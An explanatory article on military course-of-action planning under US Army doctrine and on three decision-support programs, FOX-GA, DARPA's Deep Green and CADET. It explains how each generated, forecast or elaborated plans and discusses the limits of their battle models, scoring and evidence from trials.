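# AI course-of-action generation in military planning and the commander's responsibility for the plan

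## What a course of action is and how a military staff produces one

In military planning, a course of action (COA) is one possible way to carry out a mission. It specifies who does what, where, when and why. A headquarters normally prepares several, works out what would probably happen under each, and presents them to the commander, who chooses one and issues orders to carry it out.

Since the 1990s, researchers and defence agencies have built software to take over parts of this work. They first used genetic algorithms (programs that repeatedly combine candidate solutions and discard the weaker ones) and more recently language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text). The tools have similar names, but some invent plans, some fill in the details of an officer's plan, and some rank plans. To tell them apart, one has to know how officers plan without such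 software.

### Commander and staff

A commander is the officer who holds legal authority over a unit and gives its orders. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes one such unit, a US Army brigade, as having thousands of soldiers and hundreds of vehicles, along with helicopters, artillery, engineers, medical units and repair shops. Nobody can plan the movements of all these alone, so the commander has a staff of officers who analyse, calculate and write on the commander's behalf. Each has a speciality, such as intelligence, logistics or fires (artillery and other long-range weapons). Staff officers do not hold the commander's authority. A logistics officer can report that the fuel will run out on the second day, but only the commander can decide to attack anyway.

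Current U.S. Army doctrine holds that planning is "commander driven and staff supported", a principle that three officers of the 101st Airborne Division cite from the Army's manual on the operations process in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy. By their account, the commander frames the problem, defines the end state, selects the decisive operation and accepts the risk. The staff keeps its estimates up to date, synchronizes the parts, compares options and turns the commander's guidance into finished documents. In an earlier edition of the manual, *ADP 5-0* (2012), the commander already drives the process, while the staff helps with understanding the situation, making and implementing decisions, controlling operations and assessing progress.

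Commanders convey their thinking to the staff mainly through the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Under the U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), they keep refining their description of the operation throughout planning and fighting, until the operation ends. Commanders also remain responsible for the result when they delegate work to the staff.

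### The seven steps

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the US Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. It has changed little over the years. The cover of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* (1997) lists the seven steps, and *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) keeps them with small changes of wording. The planning chapters then moved to *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). Planning tools built in 2000 and in 2025 therefore have to support much the same process.

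1. **Receipt of mission.** An order arrives from the next higher headquarters. The commander gives initial guidance, the staff draws up a planning timeline, and the headquarters sends out a warning order, a short notice that lets subordinate units begin to prepare.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff combs the order for the tasks it states and the tasks it only implies, lists limits and assumptions, and studies the ground and the enemy. Out of this come a restated mission, the commander's intent and planning guidance, criteria for comparing options later, and a second warning order.
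3. **COA development.** Planners invent several ways of doing the mission. Each takes the form of a sketch and a written statement.
4. **COA analysis.** The staff wargames each option against expected enemy reactions. The products are corrected COAs, a list of decisions that the commander will probably face during the battle, and a table called the synchronization matrix.
5. **COA comparison.** The staff scores the surviving options against the criteria from mission analysis and arrives at a recommendation.
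6. **COA approval.** The commander picks one, alters one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to work. A third warning order follows the choice.
7. **Orders production, dissemination and transition.** The staff writes the operation order and hands the plan to the people who will run it.

Staffs often compare COAs with a decision matrix, which scores each COA on a set of criteria, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results. Choosing the weights is harder than the arithmetic. In April 2016 the Army issued a change to its 2014 manual that, among other things, corrected errors in the instructions for weighting the criteria.

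The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects observations from exercises and operations, warns in its MDMP handbook that errors from the early steps become more troublesome as planning goes on. Kuczynski (2023), also writing for the Center, adds in *Military Decision-Making Process* that the method works only if the commander is involved and the staff has practised it.

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters may use only a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and must leave the rest to its subordinates. With 36 hours until an attack, a brigade staff has 12 hours to plan. According to Rasch and colleagues, manual planning takes so long that staffs must sharply cut the number and variety of options they examine. The practical case for software is that it could help staffs examine more options in the time they have, even if computers are no better at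 tactics than officers.

A division in sustained combat plans continuously. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on large-scale combat operations, Harrell (2026) describes three groups working at the same time: one controls the current fight, one plans the next, and a plans cell looks beyond that. He estimates that a properly manned plans cell can complete the military decision-making process (MDMP) in about two days, and considers it unrealistic to do so every day, especially for more than one course of action (COA).

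Joint planning, in which the army, navy, air force and other services plan together, also has seven steps in nearly the same order, as the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy teaches it from the 2011 joint manual. It is larger in scale, and the headquarters must involve subordinate commanders from several services and partners from outside the military. NATO staffs likewise analyse the mission, develop and compare COAs, and bring them to a commander for decision. The main difference is above the commander. The North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit, must approve the alliance's operation plans, and each government decides which of its forces to contribute.

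### What a course of action looks like

The sketch is a map overlay, which officers traditionally draw on a transparent acetate sheet, using symbols for units, arrows for movements, and lines for boundaries and objectives. The statement describes the plan in words. Rasch and colleagues give the example "Task Force Arrow attacks along axis Bull", with the stated purpose of finishing the destruction of an enemy unit, the 2nd Red Battalion. A task force here is a temporary grouping of units for one job, and an axis is a named route of advance.

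That line gives the who, what and where. The when usually comes from the order in which the statement lists its actions. The why needs its own clause. In another example from the same paper, a mechanized infantry task force attacks to destroy one enemy battalion *in order to prevent* it and a second battalion from going on the offensive. Meanwhile, the artillery suppresses four objectives in a set order. A reader cannot easily infer the purpose from the sketch, because an arrow pointing at an enemy battalion looks the same whether the aim is to destroy it, pin it down or draw its attention from somewhere else.

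*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) puts the usual minimum number of COAs at three. For Arrow's mission, a planner might propose an attack straight up axis Bull; a feint along Bull while a second task force circles through wooded ground to the north; and a defence that lets the Red battalion advance and then strikes its flank.

Who develops the options varies more than the manuals suggest. In Kott and colleagues' account, the commander typically develops them and the staff works out the details. Harrell describes divisions in which the plans cell develops them, usually in a meeting of planners, and the rest of the staff may not scrutinize the results enough. A program that proposes COAs might therefore do work that the commander did in one headquarters and a major did in another.

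### Five tests before the detailed work

Under US doctrine a COA has to pass five screening tests:

- *Feasible:* the unit can do it with the time, space and resources available.
- *Acceptable:* the expected gain justifies the cost and the risk.
- *Suitable:* it accomplishes the mission and stays within the commander's intent and guidance.
- *Distinguishable:* it differs significantly from the other COAs.
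- *Complete:* it covers the whole job. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a planning chart, words this as addressing all the tasks.

Feasibility is the criterion closest to plain calculation. Suppose axis Bull is 40 kilometres long and Arrow's column averages 10 kilometres an hour. The lead vehicles need four hours, so a plan that has them on the objective after two is not feasible. Real cases are harder because the quantities depend on each other. Kott and colleagues give the example of a unit that takes a longer route to avoid detection. The detour changes when the unit arrives and therefore which enemy it meets, and the resulting losses and fuel consumption change what it can still do. Computers handle such dependencies well, but some of the inputs are guesses about the enemy. A feasibility result is only as reliable as its estimates, and Kott and colleagues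 observe that planners frequently disagree over losses, supply consumption and enemy reactions.

Completeness can largely be checked against a list, but someone must first decide what belongs on it, and spotting the implied tasks in an order takes experience. For distinguishability, a program could count the differences Kott and colleagues name, such as the forces used, the unit making the main effort, and the use of terrain, but whether those differences are big enough to give the commander a real choice is a matter of opinion.

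The other two tests, suitability and acceptability, require judgement. To judge suitability, the staff must interpret the commander's intent. If the purpose was to keep a road open for the rest of the division, Arrow could destroy the 2nd Red Battalion and still fail by wrecking the only bridge. Acceptability requires more judgement, because the staff must weigh different kinds of things against each other. A staff may estimate that the direct attack will cause sixty casualties, and that the northern route will cause twenty casualties and a six-hour delay. Even if both estimates are sound, further computation cannot settle whether saving six hours is worth forty more casualties.

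### Wargaming and the synchronization matrix

A COA that passes the tests is still only an outline. In wargaming, the staff plays it against the enemy's most likely or most dangerous course of action, in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. For example, the operations officer says that Arrow crosses its start line. Another officer, usually from intelligence, plays the enemy and commits the Red reserve from the east. The staff must then find a way to stop the reserve, and may discover that the artillery is still busy elsewhere.

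Staffs rarely have time to wargame the whole battlefield, and the 2014 manual illustrates three ways to narrow the area they examine. The belt method divides the ground into strips across the line of advance, the avenue-in-depth method follows one approach from beginning to end, and the box method covers a single critical area in detail.

The results go into the synchronization matrix, a table with time across the top and functions down the side. An invented fragment for Arrow's attack might look like this, with H as the hour at which the attack starts:

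| | H−2 to H | H to H+2 | H+2 to H+4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected enemy action | 2nd Red Battalion holds its positions | Red artillery shells the column | Red reserve counterattacks from the east |
| Manoeuvre | Arrow moves to its start line | Arrow attacks along axis Bull | Arrow takes the objective; a reserve company blocks to the east |
| Intelligence | Drones watch the Red reserve | Drones report when the reserve moves | Scouts search beyond the objective |
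| Fires | Artillery suppresses Red positions | Artillery shifts to the Red guns | Artillery fires on the counterattack |
| Logistics | Fuel trucks refill Arrow's vehicles | Ambulances move up behind Arrow | Ammunition trucks reach Arrow |

Each column of the table shows whether the parts of the force support each other at that moment, and each row shows whether one part has time to complete all its assigned tasks. The table becomes more detailed as the fight approaches. Harrell has the plans cell work day by day, then has another cell refine the table to an hourly scale, and considers blocks of two or four hours the most useful for a division.

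The matrix looks like a timetable, but Kott and colleagues caution against using it as one. Officers expect the battle to depart from it. Staffs do the analysis to find out whether a COA is feasible, how likely it is to succeed against a particular enemy plan, and at what points the units must act together.

The wargame and the detailed planning around it require a lot of work from a few people. Rasch and colleagues describe a brigade's primary staff of four or five officers, captains to lieutenant colonels, who spend two to eight hours on it with the support of a much larger subordinate staff, often in a tent attached to their vehicles. Kott and colleagues give the same range of hours and a team of three or four for a division of 12,000 soldiers and over 3,000 weapons. These estimates are not independent, since Kott worked on both papers and both present software meant to shorten this step.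 Harrell, writing more recently, describes a division plans cell of nine people, which he finds still lacks specialists in protection and in command and control. The problem can be considerably worse in a battalion. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, observes that inexperience there typically leaves most of the plan to one officer, who concentrates on movement and manoeuvre.

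Many staffs do the wargame badly or leave it out. Harrell reports that divisions in exercises commonly go from COA development straight to selecting targets without analysis, or try to fit development and analysis into one meeting, which fails because the analysis needs finished COAs. Schuler, in *War-Gaming*, calls COA analysis the least understood step of the MDMP and one that units seldom practise. According to a U.S. Army bulletin article, the Army's schools teach no standard wargame, and staffs fall back on improvised rules. The definition in NATO's wargaming handbook requires players who make decisions, game mechanics that create friction, and feedback on the results, so a hurried talk around the map may hardly count as a wargame. Software that performs worse than an ideal staff may therefore still do better than a tired staff that would have skipped the step.

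### Four jobs for software

*Generation* means inventing a COA. The program is given the mission, forces and terrain, and proposes, for example, that Arrow attack along axis Bull or not attack at all. This happens in the third step of the MDMP. Rasch and colleagues call it highly creative and deliberately left it out of the system they tested.

*Elaboration* starts from a COA that a human has supplied and works out the tasks, timings and resources. In the tool that Kott and colleagues built, an officer enters roughly 2 to 20 high-level tasks and receives a plan of up to 500 actions. The idea is still the officer's, but those 500 actions contain many small choices that nobody in the headquarters made.

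A *feasibility check* tests a plan against limits such as time, distance, fuel and available units. It can show that Arrow will reach the objective two hours late, but it does not determine whether to go. Elaboration usually involves some checking, since a program cannot schedule a march without calculating how long it takes, but a check can also be run on its own on a plan that officers worked out by hand.

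*Recommendation* means ranking plans or proposing one, and it belongs to the comparison step. Unlike a check, it requires a judgment about how much one outcome is worth against another. A program can make a recommendation without anyone intending it to. If it checks three COAs and lists them in order of predicted casualties, the list ranks them as if casualties mattered most, and an officer who reads it from the top is getting a recommendation.

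## Two early systems that generated options or futures: FOX-GA and Deep Green

FOX-GA, a research program of the late 1990s, generated and ranked courses of action for a US Army brigade. In Deep Green, a project that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started in 2007, the commander devised most of the options and the computer predicted what each might lead to. Both relied on a fast, simplified simulation of battle, and neither is known to have entered regular use in units.

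### How FOX-GA breeds plans

*FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) describes a program meant to give staffs at brigade level and below more options than they could think up in the time they had, which was sometimes enough for no more than one. Older programs, such as Lockheed's AirLand Battle Management, already generated COAs automatically. FOX-GA also estimated how each COA would fare in combat against an expected enemy.

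The staff uses the program in the MDMP after receiving the mission and listing what the enemy might do. The 1998 version handled only one scenario, in which a mechanized infantry brigade attacks an enemy mechanized infantry battalion.

FOX-GA represents plans in a compact form so that it can combine them. It first reduces the map to a grid of two to five avenues of approach, the corridors along which units can attack, and lines of defensible terrain that cross them at the narrow places where a defender would want to stand. It then encodes each plan as a string of 36 binary digits. The string covers ten variables, including the placement of battalions in the avenues, each unit's priority for shared resources, the conditions for bypassing an enemy, and the use of the reserve. One plan, for example, sends a mechanized battalion down one avenue and three other battalions in column down the next.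 Hayes and Schlabach put the number of valid plans at about 45 billion.

Such a plan contains much less than the COAs that staffs draw up. It sets a starting layout and some general instructions, and the simulator's rules determine what each unit does once the fighting starts. The ten variables cover who, what and where, but not the purpose of the attack.

A genetic algorithm improves a collection of strings by a procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. In FOX-GA it runs as follows:

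1. The program creates a population of plans at random.
2. It pairs the plans at random, cuts both strings of a pair at the same random point, and swaps the tails. Each pair of parents thereby produces two children. This is called crossover.
3. It makes occasional random changes to the children's digits, at a rate of 2.5 percent. This is mutation, and it brings in features that neither parent had.
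4. It checks that each child is a legal plan.
5. It fights every plan in a simulated battle and gives it a score, called its fitness.
6. It keeps the better plans and starts again from the second step, for as many generations as the user has asked for.

Suppose, in an invented example with only six digits, that the parents are 110010 and 001101 and the cut falls in the middle. The children are 110101 and 001010. If the first three digits represent the placing of the battalions and the last three the use of the reserve, the first child combines one parent's layout with the other parent's use of the reserve. The method works when a good part of one plan is still good inside another, which is often the case. But a layout may have worked only because the reserve stood behind it, and separating the two by crossover destroys what made the plan good. The program can detect this only by simulating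 the child.

### How the simulated battle scores a plan

Most of the work went into the simulator. Hayes and Schlabach estimate that it took 95 percent of the programming effort.

Enemy units start on the first two lines of defensible terrain, and the brigade starts in its assembly areas. At each time step, the simulator computes losses at every grid intersection where both sides have units. It uses the force ratio, a comparison of the two sides' strengths that analysts have long used and that is based on studies of past battles. Each unit then follows combat rules to stay put or move one intersection forward, backward or sideways. The battle ends when fighting has stopped in every avenue, or after 20 steps.

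Each plan goes through this against six scripted enemy plans that represent typical choices of an enemy commander. The fitness score is the average over the six battles, and the user chooses between two ways of scoring them. The enemy-oriented mode counts only the change in the relative strength of the forces, while the terrain-oriented mode also counts how much ground the brigade has won or lost. The same plans can therefore rank differently for a commander who needs a hill and one who needs to wear down an enemy battalion.

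A genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with near-copies of the best plan, but a staff needs distinguishable COAs. Programmers prevent this with niching, a rule that stops one kind of plan from crowding out the others. Many niching methods let the groups emerge as the algorithm runs. Hayes and Schlabach feared that planners would not recognise such groups as different, so they defined the groups in advance. Two plans belong to the same family if they place the battalions in the avenues in the same way. When two parents have produced two children, the program keeps the fittest of the four, and then the fittest remaining plan from another family. Hayes and Schlabach chose layout partly because differences in it are easy to see on a map. However, two plans with the same layout count as variants of one idea even if they use the reserve very differently, which an officer might consider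 the most important part of the plan.

At the end, the user reviews the 10 to 20 highest-scoring plans, without being bound by the scores, and picks three to five for detailed work. If none is suitable, the user changes inputs such as the allowable risk and runs the program again.

### Speed, and what the comparison with other searches measured

FOX-GA evaluated 50 plans a second on a workstation of the time, simulating six battles per plan, or 300 battles a second. Hayes and Schlabach estimate that a staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one friendly COA against one enemy COA, so 300 battles would take 50 to 75 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage, because a wargame by hand yields more than the losses and ground that the simulator mostly counts.

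Hayes and Schlabach also compared the genetic algorithm with two simpler searches. One generated plans at random, and the other added hill climbing, improving each plan by small changes as long as its score kept rising. The ten best plans from the purely random search were far worse than those from the other two. Hill climbing produced plans in 45 families and FOX-GA in only 23, but FOX-GA's plans were better within any given family. Hayes and Schlabach prefer a smaller set of better options, which seems right for a staff with two hours left.

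However, all three searches used the same simulator and scoring, so the result shows only that the genetic algorithm is good at finding plans that score well. It does not show whether such plans would win battles, or whether experienced officers would expect them to.

### The missing test, and a test of a sister program

The 1998 paper reports no quantitative data from officers. It mentions promising demonstrations and enthusiastic early users, and announces a detailed evaluation for that summer. In the early work, users' control over the inputs and final choices, and the way the program presented its results, mattered far more to acceptance than the designers had expected.

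The evaluation may well have taken place, but its results do not appear in a later paper, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's *Weasel*. That paper describes Fox as one of three tools. CoRaven estimates the enemy's position from intelligence reports, Weasel lists the enemy COAs that fit the analyst's assumptions, and Fox then looks for friendly COAs that do well against them. The only controlled test the paper reports is of Weasel, and that test is the nearest thing to evidence about how officers worked with this family of programs.

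Eighteen members of the US armed forces took part, nine from the Army and nine from the Air Force. The five with at least six years' service counted as experts and the other thirteen as intermediates. Each worked through three scenarios, using a different method for each. In two of the methods, participants first listed enemy COAs by hand. They then either chose between their own set and Weasel's, or saw Weasel's set and could revise their own. In the remaining method, they saw Weasel's set before they began. Two evaluators with Army experience scored every set from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely (correlations of 0.90 to 0.99).

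Sets made with Weasel's help scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.018). The gain came from the intermediates (p = 0.0002). The experts' scores did not change significantly (p = 0.251), but with five people this is weak evidence either way. With Weasel's help, the difference between the intermediates' and experts' scores was no longer significant.

In the third scenario, Hayes and colleagues deliberately left every enemy plan that covered all the approaches off Weasel's list. Average scores did not fall, but five participants made the same omission with the program's help (the paper gives three in one place), compared with one working by hand. Three of the five were experts, and four had drawn up their own lists before seeing Weasel's. An earlier study of a flight-planning aid had suggested that working first protects people from copying a machine's mistakes, but here it apparently did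 not. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, and because two of the three methods had people work first, four out of five is about what chance would produce.

The omission matters because Fox scores its plans against whatever enemy COAs it receives. If none of them has the enemy defending every avenue, a plan that depends on finding an avenue open will score too well, and no later step in the program will correct the score.

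### The difficulty of scoring plans with a coarse battle model

Hayes and Schlabach knew that their simulator was crude, but they had a good argument for using it. Training simulations took several hours to run one battle. At three hours each, testing 3,000 plans against six enemies would take more than six years, while FOX-GA did it in a minute. They also argued that very accurate predictions make little sense when nobody knows what the enemy will do, and that an officer reviews the shortlist anyway. In their view, rough scores are good enough to separate reasonable plans from hopeless ones.

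The argument holds for errors that affect all plans equally. If the simulator underestimates every plan's losses by 20 percent, the ranking does not change. Errors that favour one kind of plan are more dangerous. If a simulator ignores traffic jams, plans that send three battalions down one road will look better than they are, and a search that keeps the best of thousands will select those plans. The more plans a program searches, the more of the apparent quality of its winners may come from the simulator's mistakes, so adding computing power makes the problem worse unless the battle model also improves.

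In the final review, an officer can reject a bad plan on the shortlist but cannot recover a good plan that the simulator scored too low to include, because the officer never sees it.

Averaging involves a judgement, because it treats the six enemy plans as equally likely and lets good results against five offset a catastrophe against the sixth. Suppose a cautious plan scores 60 against all six, while a bold plan scores 90 against five and 0 against the sixth. The bold plan ranks higher, with an average of 75, even though one of the six enemy plans would destroy the brigade. Hayes and Schlabach describe the average as a way to favour robust plans, and it often will be, but a commander could reasonably refuse this trade-off, or accept it in some situations and not in others.

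The six enemy plans are also fixed, so the enemy never chooses a new plan in response to the brigade's. Later work tried to loosen this restriction. *Leveraging Agent Based Simulation for Rapid Course of Action Development* (Barry and Koehler, 2005) reports a four-day experiment in which two opposing teams developed COAs and used quick, low-detail simulations to see the results. Schlabach continued to work on comparing friendly and enemy plans. He is named on the 2008 filings behind a patent application on the legal information site Justia. The invention is meant to let users spend their effort weighing the variables instead of finding them.

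Finally, a score can only reflect what the model contains. FOX-GA's fitness functions count the strength of both sides and, in one mode, terrain. The 36 digits include nothing about civilians, so a plan that fights through a town to take its objective would score the same as one that goes around the town, if the military losses and the ground gained were equal.

### Deep Green: the commander sketches and the computer looks ahead

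FOX-GA was for planning before a battle, while Deep Green grew out of the worry that plans go out of date soon after the battle starts. Hill (2001) had already pointed out in his dissertation, *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation*, that planners can only react when the battle takes a turn that their few COAs did not include. He wanted a continuous stream of battlefield reports to feed the planning.

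DARPA asked industry for Deep Green proposals on July 16, 2007, according to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007). John Surdu, an Army officer, managed the programme. Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007) quotes its aim as providing "tools to help the commander rapidly generate courses of action". In that wording, the commander generates the courses of action and the tools help. The planned system had three main parts, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, which reproduces much of the solicitation.

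The *Commander's Associate* was the part of Deep Green that officers would see. A commander would draw on a map and explain the drawing aloud, and a component called Sketch to Plan would turn both into a brigade COA and fill in the details. Another component, Sketch to Decide, would show upcoming decisions and let the commander ask "what if" questions.

The simulator, *Blitzkrieg*, would very quickly play options for all sides against each other and produce many qualitatively different futures, including feasible ones that no human had expected.

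*Crystal Ball* would control the simulator and store the futures in a branching graph. During the operation, it would use reports from the Army's command systems to update the likelihood of each future, and would estimate each one's value and the flexibility it left. It would remove futures that had become very unlikely. If a future was becoming more likely and had no prepared response, it would prompt the commander to sketch one. The process would then repeat.

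Take Task Force Arrow's attack along axis Bull as an illustration. The commander has sketched the attack, and the staff thinks the Red reserve will come from the east (60 percent) or the west (40 percent). Scouts then report Red vehicles driving west. Suppose that such a report would arrive 80 percent of the time if the reserve were really going west, and 10 percent of the time if it were going east and the movement was a feint. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

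0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

The western future has risen from 40 to 84 percent, and if Arrow's commander has no option prepared for it, the system should prompt for one now, before the reserve arrives. A second, independent report of the same kind would lower the eastern future to about 2 percent, and a program might well delete it. But if the enemy staged both movements, the reports were not independent, and the program has deleted the future that is about to happen. The forecast therefore depends on the 80 and 10 percent figures, which someone has to estimate for an opponent who is trying to falsify them.

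The number of futures is also a problem. Three friendly options against three enemy options make nine combinations. If each can end in four different ways, that is 36 futures, and a second round of choices from each of them makes 1,296. This is why the simulator had to be fast and the graph needed pruning. It also made the weakness of FOX-GA's scoring a harder problem for Deep Green, because Crystal Ball needed a model good enough to estimate the probability of whole sequences of events during the battle, while FOX-GA needed one good enough to rank plans.

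Surdu wanted the computer to consider more than losses and terrain. He told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that a commander who blows up a bridge knows that nobody can cross it. The computer was meant to point out the further effects, such as supplies not reaching the troops and people being unable to get to work. Forecasting such effects requires a model of the town as well as the battle.

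### What DARPA bought, and why the systems did not spread

DARPA postponed the idea of machine-made plans. It wrote in the solicitation that "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", but still planned a few modest efforts to generate them. The option-generating programs would begin by making "clever mutations" of the options that humans had drawn, much as FOX-GA mutated its own strings, and would join the system in later phases. In the long run, DARPA expected both the commander and the computer to supply options.

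According to Defense Industry Daily, BAE Systems won a $5.2 million contract in June 2008 and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) won one for $6.6 million, each to develop the full Deep Green system. The outlet dates SAIC's award to June 2009, but the contract number suggests 2008, and the work was due to finish by the end of July 2009. A separate company was hired to do the testing. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) gives the share for the university's Information Sciences Institute as $5.9 million. DARPA planned two tests in each phase, about six months apart, and the second would determine whether the system had met its goals for that phase.

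The solicitation, the press reports and the contract notices contain no results from those tests and no official reason for the programme's end. They also don't show which parts the contractors finished or whether automatic generation was ever more than a plan.

The reluctance of field leaders is the one documented obstacle. DARPA described it before anyone had built Deep Green, so it cannot be a judgment of the software. The passage, as Defense Industry Daily reproduces it, cites no survey or count. This reluctance explains the decision to let commanders draw the options, but since Deep Green let them do so, it does not explain the system's fate well. CADET, the elaboration tool that Kott and colleagues built, also left officers to devise the strategy, partly because a program that devises its own can hardly follow the one its user has set.

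While the programme was running, Defense Industry Daily thought that such a tool could become a crutch or a distraction, that it would need too much technical support on a battlefield, and that nearly every earlier system had either failed to help or made its users dependent on it. These forecasts by an outside observer may be right, and so may the suspicion that the simulator could not produce trustworthy probabilities, but nobody involved is on record giving either as the reason.

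The limited evidence on FOX-GA suggests that it was not rejected. The only recorded reactions are favourable, but they were reported by its designers, who are not neutral. Its funding came through a research agreement with the Army Research Laboratory, and in 1998 the program could still plan only one kind of battle on one kind of map. A brigade could hardly have adopted it in that state, whatever its officers thought of the plans.

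## CADET and the Fort Leavenworth trial: software that works out and checks an officer's plan

With the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), an officer devised the plan and the software did the hours of detailed work that followed. According to Ground, Kott and Budd's *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh software company, began work on it in 1996 with money from a federal programme for small-business research. Several papers about CADET are dated 2015 or 2016, but the system and its trials date from about 2002 or earlier. Two trials compared its plans with officers' plans, so there is more evidence about it than about FOX-GA or Deep Green.

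### From twenty tasks to five hundred

An officer enters the sketch and statement through a separate drawing tool. According to Kott and colleagues, a typical input contains 5 to 50 units, 50 to 500 map features such as boundaries and corridors, 2 to 20 high-level tasks for both sides, and a similar number of rules about the timing of those tasks. CADET then takes about 20 seconds on a laptop of the period to produce a plan of up to 500 actions.

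It does so with a library of task types. Each type comes with procedures for splitting the task into smaller ones, finding a unit and a route, and estimating time, supplies and losses. The program repeats these steps until no task is left:

1. It picks the unfinished task that has the least freedom in time or the highest priority.
2. If the task is still too general, it adds the smaller tasks that make it up.
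3. It narrows the times at which each affected task can start and end.
4. Once a task is specific enough, it assigns a unit and a time slot, and records the fuel, ammunition and losses that result.

The program works in batches of 10 to 20 new tasks, about 5 percent of a finished plan. Kott and colleagues observed that much larger or much smaller batches produced worse plans. A batch of this size lets each decision draw on the ones before it without fixing too much in advance.

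When the officer's plan calls for artillery to lay a minefield from a distance, the procedure first looks for artillery belonging to the division and, if there is none, for the guns that support the main effort. If the guns are out of range, it adds a march to the nearest point from which they can reach the site. If they are short of fuel or mines, it adds a resupply before the march. It calculates the firing time by dividing the number of rounds by the guns' combined rate of fire. With invented figures, 96 rounds from six howitzers that each fire two a minute take eight minutes. From the one symbol the officer drew, the procedure can add a supply run, a march and a fire mission to the plan, and it also chooses which guns to use.

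CADET stores a window of possible start times for each task. In one of the paper's rules, seizing an objective must start between 30 minutes and two hours before securing it. Suppose the seizure can start between H+1 and H+3, and the securing between H and H+4. Under the rule, securing can start no earlier than H+1:30. Its latest start stays at H+4, because the rule alone would allow a start as late as H+5. The window for securing shrinks from four hours to two and a half, and the program passes the change on to every task tied to the securing task.

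CADET fills the windows by taking the first unit on its list of candidates and trying start times from earliest to latest until it finds one at which the unit is free. If there is none, it tries the next unit. Kott and colleagues had planned a more elaborate method, but this one ran faster and its results were easier for users to understand. It does not look ahead, however, so a minor task can take the only engineer company shortly before a river crossing needs it. Starting with the most constrained tasks makes such clashes rarer but does not rule them out.

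For movement, a standard shortest-path algorithm searches a network of passable terrain and can favour either speed or concealment. For losses, the developers adapted a model by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. In simplified notation, it has the form

attacker's losses = K × a × (D ÷ A)^0.41

defender's losses = K × d × (D ÷ A)^−0.41

Here A is the attacker's strength, D is the defender's strength adjusted for terrain and posture, K is a constant, and a and d are factors for the posture of each side. Doubling the attacker's strength lowers the attacker's losses by about 25 percent and raises the defender's by about 33 percent.

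Ground and colleagues found that Dupuy's original equations gave results that users did not expect. They brought in panels of serving and retired officers and changed the equations and coefficients to match the officers' experience. This probably made users more willing to accept the tool. It also means that CADET's loss estimates quickly reproduce what experienced officers would guess, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that either is right.

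### How an enemy reaction enters the plan

CADET has rules that reproduce the action, reaction and counteraction of a staff's wargame. Kott and colleagues illustrate them with a forward passage of lines, in which one unit moves through the positions of a friendly unit holding the front and then attacks the enemy beyond. Both units are exposed to artillery during the passage.

In the example, one brigade passes through another at about H+2:15. The rule for this task searches for enemy artillery within range of the crossing. If it finds any, it adds an enemy task, artillery fire on the crossing points, which starts 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. The rule for that enemy task searches for friendly artillery within range and adds two friendly tasks, locating the enemy guns and firing on them. Both start when the enemy fire does, and the counter-fire also ends with it.

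The scheduler reserves guns and ammunition for these tasks as it does for any others, so the force has counter-fire prepared before the enemy starts shelling. If no friendly guns are in range, the rule adds no tasks, and the plan includes the enemy barrage but no counter-fire.

The chain stops at this point. Friendly counter-fire is also artillery fire, which the enemy could answer in the same way, so without a limit the rules would call each other forever. Kott and colleagues fixed the depth at three because experts advised it and because further steps in their experiments added detail without helping the user. Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. If each predicted response had a hypothetical 60 percent chance of being right, the reaction and the counteraction would both be right 36 percent of the time. With two more steps, all four predictions would be right only 13 percent of the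 time.

The limit leaves out the enemy's response to the counter-fire, which would be the fourth step. An artillery officer would raise this because, as Ground and colleagues explain, a battery that has fired must be ready to move before the enemy finds it.

CADET also does not compare alternatives at any of these steps. Its rules produce one plausible enemy reaction, and the program plans against it. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent enemy might avoid this reaction because it would expose the enemy's own forces, in which case a large part of the plan would be wrong. They rely on the experts who wrote the rules to have accounted for the likely counteractions.

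Officers who read the finished plans found them far-sighted. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, call this foresight "largely an illusion". CADET works backwards from the key events in the officer's COA and adds preparations for them, so early tasks in the plan look far-sighted. It does not reason about deception. If the enemy kept its guns hidden until the second brigade had moved, CADET would have planned for this only if the officer had thought of it and entered it.

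### Why CADET finishes a plan that cannot work

Many planning programs backtrack when they run into a contradiction, undoing recent decisions and trying others until the plan satisfies every constraint. CADET backtracks in only a few cases. It usually completes the plan with the contradiction in it and highlights where the plan breaks a limit.

In the earlier example of the seizing and securing tasks, division headquarters might want the objective secured from H+1 because a supply convoy is due. Securing cannot start before H+1:30, so no schedule fits. A backtracking program might assign a different unit or drop a supporting task, but CADET would leave the half-hour gap in the plan and mark it. The officer might then let the convoy wait, ask division for a later time, or start the attack earlier.

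Kott and colleagues chose this design after watching how planners dealt with such problems. Most of the breaches concerned timing, and others concerned supplies or an unfavourable ratio of forces. Users often found a way around them that depended on details of the situation, or simply allowed them. According to the paper, the typical response was "I am willing to accept this risk in this particular situation". Users could also judge a breach better when they saw the whole plan. Many breaches showed that the officer's original concept needed to change, and the program had no authority to change it.

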